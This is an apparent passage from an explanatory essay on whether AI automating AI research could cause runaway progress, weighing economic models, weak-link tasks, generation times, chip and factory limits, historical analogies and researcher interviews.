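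The first version of the model measures raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that researchers can easily replace chips. The second measures how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

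Both answers come from the growth in spending on computing relative to spending on staff. The first uses the price of a given amount of computing power, which fell sharply compared with wages, so companies appear to have switched to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so fast. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, as they would if researchers couldn't replace it.

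The choice between the versions largely decides whether a runaway is possible without more chips:

| σ | Condition for a runaway with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share of research > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI. They also show that a fixed ability to learn from small experiments makes no difference. If researchers can always extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs, they get a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number still stops growing. Davidson's first answer therefore works only if AI keeps getting better at extrapolation.

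The data are too weak to choose between the versions. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu could not observe research computing power. They took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. The estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, though the two figures may define experiments differently.

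An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio were constant. But then each company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, and the second version would be estimating the effect of an input that did not vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The same group suggests that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each. The first table shows that doubling is too small a change to reveal ρ. A company would have to give some teams a hundred or a thousand times as much AI labour, which AI agents may soon make affordable.

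Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study arguing that most algorithmic progress has worked like an increase in data, by letting models learn more from the data they have. If so, better algorithms would ease a shortage, though they would help less with skills for which hardly any training data exist.

### Weak links

Some research tasks may resist automation however many chips and AI researchers a company has. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In his main example, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the output of all tasks, an average that depends mostly on the lowest values. If machines account for a third of research spending, as they do in this example, making them infinitely good at everything they already do would make progress only 2.25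 times as fast.

Automating more tasks helps far more. Suppose that people still do a fraction h of the tasks they do now, and that machines do all the others infinitely well. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (⅔ · h)²

The square appears because automation helps in two ways. If the number of human tasks halves, half as much slow work remains, and the same budget pays for twice as many people on each remaining task.

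| Human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

The harmonic mean has some empirical support. Benjamin Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which he and a co-author found complementary inputs in every field, with the typical field close to the harmonic mean. That study compared the people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

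The economist Charles Jones, whose equation for research appears throughout this debate, draws the same lesson in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that people must still decide "what matrix to invert" and which hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks weak links because, as in a chain, the weakest one limits the whole. Faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of these tasks, so the large gains come late.

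In his model with Christopher Tonetti, which delays explosive growth by 75 years, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). The abstract of their paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), attributes the main benefit of automation to machines improving faster than people. A task that stays with people therefore falls further behind every year.

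Those forecasts are for the whole economy. Benjamin Jones expects much larger effects in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics, where much of it is experiments. AI research is somewhere between these two groups.

Fast enough automation can also overcome the weak links. Suppose that the number of human researchers is constant, machines do their own tasks almost perfectly and r is 1. Research effort then has to double with each doubling of software quality to keep progress steady. By the formula, effort doubles when h falls by 29 percent. Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling of software quality lets AI take over more than 29 percent of the tasks people still do, and slows if AI takes over less. The network model by Davidson and colleagues has the same property.

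Anthropic's figures allow a very rough comparison with the threshold. The share of work that AI does mostly by itself rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, so the remaining share fell by about a quarter. If software quality doubles every nine months, the remaining share fell by 41 percent per doubling, well above the threshold. If quality doubles every 4.5 months, the fall is 23 percent, which does not reach the threshold. The comparison favors AI, because supervised work still has a human part and the last tasks are probably the hardest to automate.

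*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes gains in efficiency from gains in capability, but only gains in capability remove weak links. With greater efficiency, a company could run a thousand times as many AI researchers and still have to wait for the same few people to decide what to try next.

### Generation time

Even with no weak links and plenty of chips, improvements take time to have an effect. In the equations for r, every gain speeds up research immediately, but a better training method helps to find the next one only after someone has trained a model with it and put that model to work. Generation time is the length of one cycle of the feedback loop, from a better system to the next system built with its help.

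Ord showed in August 2026 that this delay changes what kind of growth is possible. If the gain is the square of current capability and feedback is continuous, then dA/dt = A². Starting from A = 1, with time measured in generations, capability grows without limit as time approaches one generation.

Now let the same gains arrive in steps:

A(next) = A + A²

With a fixed generation time of six months, this gives:

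| Months | Capability | Average doubling time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 6 months |
| 12 | 6 | 3.8 months |
| 18 | 42 | 2.1 months |
| 24 | 1,806 | 1.1 months |
| 30 | 3,263,442 | 17 days |

The number of digits roughly doubles with each later step. This is doubly exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's forecast. It never reaches infinity, because any finite period contains only a finite number of steps and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of rules much steeper than squaring. The doubling time still shrinks towards zero, so a shrinking doubling time is not evidence of a vertical asymptote.

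For capability to reach infinity in finite time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Halving it each time would be fast enough, but generations of 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that the only other condition is that the gains add up to an unlimited total. The gains don't have to grow from one generation to the next, so adding the same amount each time would be enough.

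Since no real process can take zero time, Ord concludes that growth without a vertical asymptote is the normal outcome for a strong loop. The lack of an asymptote would make little practical difference to a company whose systems became three million times as capable in 30 months.

Burtsev finds a related limit on how quickly a loop can amplify an improvement. In his model, where the strength of feedback divided by the rising difficulty of research must exceed 1, no amount of extra research capacity can push the growth rate of a small gain above

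ln(ratio) / generation time

With a ratio of 1.4 and a generation time of six months, a small gain takes at least 12 months to double. More researchers or chips won't shorten that minimum, but cutting the generation time to three months would halve it.

### Training runs, chips and factories

AI research contains several feedback loops, and their cycles take very different amounts of time. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI agent rewriting its own scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), to decades, for replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips. The fastest loops also have the narrowest scope. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold will probably run out of useful changes soon if the model inside stays the same.

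Training a new model takes months. Suppose a run takes three months and researchers find a fourfold improvement in efficiency. The company can shorten the generation time by training an equally good model in about three weeks, or increase the gain per generation by spending the full three months on a better one. Companies have good reasons to prefer the better model, since customers pay for better models, but only shortening the generation time moves the loop closer to a vertical asymptote. Ord expects training time to reach some minimum that further improvements can't reduce.

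This affects calculations such as the one in which software progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months. By the ninth doubling, quality doubles about every two weeks. If each new model still takes three months to train, each has to be about six doublings, or 64 times, better than its predecessor. That could happen, because researchers can improve many parts of the software between runs and upgrade some of it without retraining. But the calculation assumes that each gain immediately helps produce the next, and much of the gain can't be used that way during a three-month run.

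Transistor counts traditionally doubled about every two years, long enough for a company to complete eight consecutive three-month training runs. Chip technology therefore hardly changes during one cycle of software improvement, which is the main justification for treating computing power as fixed. Companies can still buy more existing chips, as long as manufacturers have the capacity to make them.

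Adding capacity means building factories, which takes time as well as money, and chip plants are especially expensive. Even an ordinary factory takes six months or more to build, and it can't help to build others until it is finished. If construction takes six months and the number of robots is to double every three months, each working factory has to equip three more every six months. Large gains per round could achieve this for a while, but only with enough materials, machines and sites to match.

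Ord thinks a minimum generation time would divide an AI explosion into phases. Progress would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then speed up as AI shortens each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, progress would be exponential again at a much higher rate, until it leveled off as the technology approached its limits. For example, if each generation improves capability by 50 percent, cutting the generation time from six months to one month raises yearly growth from 2.25-fold to 130-fold.

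Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. He also warns that the lack of an asymptote should not reassure us. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

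## Whether the historical record applies to AI research

The histories of machine tools, chips and robots support a simple argument about AI:

1. In industries whose products helped to make more of the same products, progress never ran away.
2. The reasons were that machines did only part of the work, improvements got harder to find, essential inputs were scarce and each cycle took a long time.
3. AI research faces the same limits at similar strength.
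4. AI that does AI research should therefore bring fast progress without self-sustaining acceleration.

The records leave little doubt that these industries never had runaway feedback, but the reasons are less clear. Most of the dispute about AI is over whether the limits on feedback are as strong in AI research as they were in factories.

### Human population growth

Three industries are a small sample, and all three bought much of their labour and materials from the rest of the economy. Human societies came closer to supplying everything their own growth needed, because more people produced more food and more ideas. Their growth accelerated.

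On average, each doubling of world population between the year 0 and 2000 took 44 percent as long as the one before. That is surprisingly fast, because in Jones's equation each doubling would take half as long as the last even if ideas never got harder to find and extra people never duplicated each other's work. Something besides the feedback between people and ideas probably contributed, or the early population figures are wrong. Still, a loop that produced its own researchers sped up for most of two thousand years, so feedback has led to accelerating progress as well as steady progress.

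Population growth is an imperfect model for AI, though. Each new person could do physical work as well as think, and farmers could often clear more land, whereas a new copy of an AI researcher needs a share of the existing chips. The closest equivalent to population growth would be an economy in which robots also build the chip factories.

Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at roughly 50 percent if AI improves only software, 75 percent if it also improves chip technology and 90 percent if robots build the chips as well. These are judgements, but the order makes sense because a loop that produces more of its own inputs has fewer outside constraints.

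### Engineers whose brains stayed the same

Yudkowsky (2013) explains the absence of a runaway differently in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. All technological progress so far has come from human brains of essentially the same design. Better chips gave engineers better tools, but not larger or faster brains, so the feedback loop was never complete. An AI could use its discoveries to run on more hardware, think faster or improve its own algorithms.

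Ray Kurzweil had extrapolated Moore's law to a time when a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued to him that minds with that much computing power ought to improve chips faster than the old trend. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got smarter, which would leave the trend unchanged. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

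Yudkowsky's extreme example is a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, so it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if researchers that fast still took 18 months to design the next generation of chips. However, only the thinking is faster in this example, and a chip factory would run at its usual speed.

Yudkowsky also argues that if the difficulty of improving chips had risen fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress. His argument leaves out the 18-fold growth in research effort, which could have kept progress exponential despite rising difficulty, but it can be corrected to account for that growth. Fully automated chip research would fail to accelerate only if β, the measure of diminishing returns, were 1 or more. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year, and with a β that high, chips could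 not have kept improving any faster than that. Transistor counts actually grew by 35 percent a year, which suggests that chip research could accelerate if computers did all of it and nothing else ran short.

Population growth accelerated even though human brains stayed the same, because more people produced more ideas. Fixed brains therefore can't fully explain why the industries that helped build themselves didn't set off runaway feedback. Those industries had no way to produce researchers, whereas AI could supply them even if it never became more intelligent than a person.

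### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Yudkowsky sees a wider disagreement about how to make forecasts. One method, the outside view, is to look at how similar cases turned out and ignore the details of the new one. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall last year's date than if they think through this year's plans. The argument from past industries to AI uses this method.

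In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas warned against forecasts that assume a past pattern will hold after the conditions behind it change. His example was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. Economists had observed it while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank began to tolerate inflation to create jobs, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. Experience curves and Moore's law could also shift when AI replaces the human researchers who produced them.

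The economist Robin Hanson defended the outside view against Yudkowsky. He argued that inventing theories about unfamiliar events is far too easy, and that we should rely on concepts that have already proved useful in familiar ones. But he still expected dramatic change, because he compared AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which started a period of much faster growth. From the pattern of these transitions, he expected the next one to make the economy double every week to every month, compared with about every 15 years when Yudkowsky wrote.

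The outside view, which forecasts a new case from similar past ones, predicts limited gains only if one compares AI with individual industries. Kurzweil compared AI with Moore's law, and an online commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky argues that when everyone finds a different comparison obvious, the new case is probably too unlike the old ones for the outside view to work.

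The criticism is fair, but Yudkowsky concedes that complicated causal models are also hard to fit to limited data. A reasonable compromise is to use the industrial records to estimate particular causes, such as the automated share and β, without assuming that the overall curve will repeat.

### How strong the limits are in AI research

The table compares the limits that held back earlier loops with those in AI research.

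| Limit | Earlier loops | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share | Perhaps 1% of the cost of a robot, and probably under 20% of chip research | 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, under high-level supervision |
| Returns to research (r) | About 5 for chips, but only about a third for the whole economy | Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, or under 1 if computing power is a bottleneck |
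| Scarce inputs | Skilled workers, expensive factories | Chips for experiments |
| Length of a cycle | About two years for a generation of chips | About three months for a large training run |

AI research seems more prone to runaway feedback than earlier industries in some ways and less prone in others. Its returns are lower than those for chips, an industry where feedback never ran away, and a shortage of chips for experiments could be enough to prevent a runaway in software. But machines already do a much larger share of the work than they did in the earlier industries, and the feedback cycle is much shorter.

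The automated share is also still growing. Chan and colleagues think this may distinguish AI from earlier loops, such as better chips running better chip design tools. Programmers had to write a new tool for each design task they wanted to automate. An AI model can take on many new tasks as it becomes more capable, so each generation may automate a larger share of the work of building the next.

Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028, AI will complete research projects that would take a person several months. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. A few tasks like these could hold up everything else, so a rapid rise in the average share of work done by AI doesn't guarantee that AI will soon do all of it.

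AI researchers also differ in how easily they can be copied. A company that has trained one can run as many copies as its chips allow and improve them all at once. By contrast, two decades after American toolmakers began using numerical control, fewer than 4 percent of their own machines had it. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

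It is less clear how much a hundred times as many researchers would achieve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that people have usually found ways to divide up research quickly enough, so a lack of researchers and other inputs held back progress more often than difficulty dividing the work. If AI multiplies the number of researchers within months, finding useful work for all of them could become the main problem. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by citing the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He expects larger gains from faster or better-designed minds than from more minds.

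History offers little guidance on this limit. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested equations like Jones's against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion. The industrial record may therefore understate what a nearly complete loop can do and overstate the value of sudden, enormous increases in research labour.

### Greater intelligence and the learning rate

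Forethought's forecast for robots uses learning rates from industries run by people. Participants in the discussion that followed *The Industrial Explosion* disagreed about whether a much more intelligent manufacturer would follow the same curves.

One possibility is that intelligence brings a one-time gain. Suppose that AI learns ten times as much as people do from each unit it makes. Then x units provide as much experience as 10x units used to, and Wright's law gives

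a · (10x)^(−b) = 10^(−b) · a · x^(−b)

The factor 10^(−b) is constant. With a learning rate of 20 percent, it cuts costs by slightly more than half, and each doubling after that still cuts them by 20 percent.

The other possibility is that AI has a higher learning rate, so its advantage keeps growing. The table compares the two possibilities for a product that people were making before AI took over production. Costs are percentages of the cost when AI took over.

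| Doublings of production since then | People, 20% learning rate | AI, 20% rate but ten times the learning per new unit | AI, 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 46% | 70% |
| 3 | 51% | 25% | 34% |
| 10 | 11% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.55% | 0.08% |

The one-time gain is worth more for the first five doublings, and the higher rate is worth more after that.

A permanently higher rate would make AI's advantage per unit grow without limit. By the twentieth doubling, people would have to make about 4,000 times as many units as AI to reach the same cost. The objection is that there is no clear reason for this ratio to keep rising if AI's intelligence stays the same.

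One answer is that less able learners can get stuck. A group of ten-year-olds paid to manufacture robots might never get one to work, however many they built. Modern engineers can calculate the strength of a rope bridge and build it correctly the first time, while early builders may have needed many failures. But a very large one-time gain would explain the bridge equally well, and the children might have reached an early plateau on a curve that everyone shares.

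Nobody in the discussion had data that could settle this, and the industrial records can't provide any, since people ran all of those industries.

For the self-building factory, the exact learning rate matters less than one might expect. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the runaway is 60 months away at a learning rate of 20 percent and 40 months away at 30 percent. Halving the initial cost of a machine while keeping the rate at 20 percent brings it to 30 months.

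In Jones's equation, a one-time gain raises the constant δ, which makes progress faster but doesn't affect whether it accelerates. Greater intelligence would change that only by lowering β, which means the difficulty of finding new ideas would have to rise more slowly for AI than for people. This is plausible if later discoveries are hard mainly because they are too complicated for human minds, but less so if they are hard because they need larger experiments.

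### Lossy self-improvement

A runaway requires AI to keep producing better AI, with bigger gains each time and no growing losses. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, doubts that these conditions will hold. Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research but thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because each cycle loses some of the potential gain.

Part of the loss occurs because AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, but a better score doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert attributes over 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training to the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers have to achieve without damaging the model's other abilities. Adding agents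 also leads to more repetition.

People also control the budget. Lambert thinks companies will let agents make small optimisations costing less than $1 million a day, but are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing power for AI to run its own experiments from start to finish. He calls this a minor obstacle, though one that better models won't remove.

Lambert published this in March 2026, and some later developments count against it. The automated share at Anthropic rose sharply over the next five months, and OpenAI quickly gave its coding agents a much larger share of its research computing power. But Lambert also predicted that 2026 would "feel like a huge step", and noted that the bottom of every S-curve feels exponential. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is compatible with that.

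It is also unclear what Lambert expects to grow linearly. A steady rise of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be linear, but because the index follows the logarithm of effective computing power, that rise would require about ten times as much effective computing power every year. The same progress could therefore be called linear or exponential, depending on whether it is measured by the score or by effective computing power.

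### Human and organisational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect advanced AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI capabilities improve. They argue that AI executives who predict a century of progress within a few years wrongly assume superintelligence will remove every obstacle outside the laboratory. Two of them set out this view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

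This is mainly an argument about AI's effects on society, which could lag far behind AI itself. A company's systems might do ten years of AI research in one year while hospitals and courts changed at their usual speed. Kapoor and colleagues do not rule that out, and they list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects that need more evidence.

Slow organisations would limit the feedback loop itself wherever it depends on the outside world. AI companies need revenue from customers to buy more chips, and a new chip factory needs permits, builders and electricity. The software loop depends on these things least, because a company can use a better model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of runaway feedback seriously, but think slow experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep even superhuman AI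 from greatly speeding up technology in general.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers are divided. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

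Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas or judging them, and often expected the work on ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. If this is right, AI could do nearly all the work of running experiments, and progress could still be limited by the need for people to come up with and judge ideas.

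Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. Both groups may therefore be biased, and it is hard to say which is more biased.

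The numbers are only a rough guide to opinion in AI research. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. Their definition of an intelligence explosion described each AI as building its successor faster than before, but called the result "exponential growth", which has a constant growth rate. The answers therefore don't show how many interviewees expected the growth rate to keep rising. The interviews also took place before most of the growth in automation during 2026.

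### From steady progress to a runaway

Even if AI research faces all the limits that earlier industries faced, those limits might not be strong enough to prevent a runaway. The outcome depends on whether the strength of the feedback loop is above or below 1.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The physicists pulled out a control rod six inches at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Then Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, ordered another twelve inches and said that this time the number would not level off. It doubled every two minutes, with each neutron producing an average of 1.0006 new ones, until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

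Fermi knew the neutron count would keep rising this time because he understood the physics and had calculated the threshold. Someone extrapolating from the earlier control-rod pulls would have expected it to level off again. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI will behave like uranium, and nobody can calculate AI's threshold nearly as precisely. Estimates of the strength of the feedback loop in AI research in 2026 range from about 0.1 to 0.56.

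A history of feedback loops that stayed below the threshold is therefore weak evidence about a loop whose automated share is rising quickly. The evidence is stronger if the remaining limits tighten as automation grows, as in the example of the self-building factory, where inputs with fixed prices came to dominate the costs. Human judgement or computing power could come to limit AI research in the same way.

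### Observations that would favour each side

Both sides expect AI to write more code, complete longer tasks and improve quickly for some time. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that a key milestone would be AI completing tasks that take a person 40 hours. The researcher thought this might be five doublings away and assumed a doubling every four months, which would mean around May 2027. Reaching the milestone by then would show that progress is fast, but not that it is self-sustaining. The observations in the table would be more informative about whether it is.

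| What to observe | Result that favours limited gains | Result that favours a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of research work | Stops falling even though models keep improving | Keeps falling quickly with each new model |
| Progress while staff and computing power stay constant | Slows down | Speeds up |
| Effect of running ten times as many AI researchers | Mostly repeated work | Much faster progress |
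| Small experiments | Remain unreliable guides to the largest models | Become better guides as AI improves |
| Source of new approaches to training | People | AI, with results that hold up in large models |
| Time between generations of models | Stays at several months | Keeps shrinking |
| Costs in factories run by AI | Fall once, then follow the old learning rate | Fall at a higher learning rate over many doublings |

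The most direct test of self-sustaining acceleration would be to measure progress while inputs stay constant. No leading company is likely to stop hiring and buying chips for this, but a long chip shortage could come close. The result for factories would take longest to appear. In the comparison of learning rates, costs under the higher rate did not fall below costs under the one-time gain until the sixth doubling of production.

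Outsiders may not see most of these results. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to measure. They suggest requiring companies to give governments and outside auditors standard figures, including the fraction of research contributions from AI. Secrecy may also increase. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to reserve more AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.
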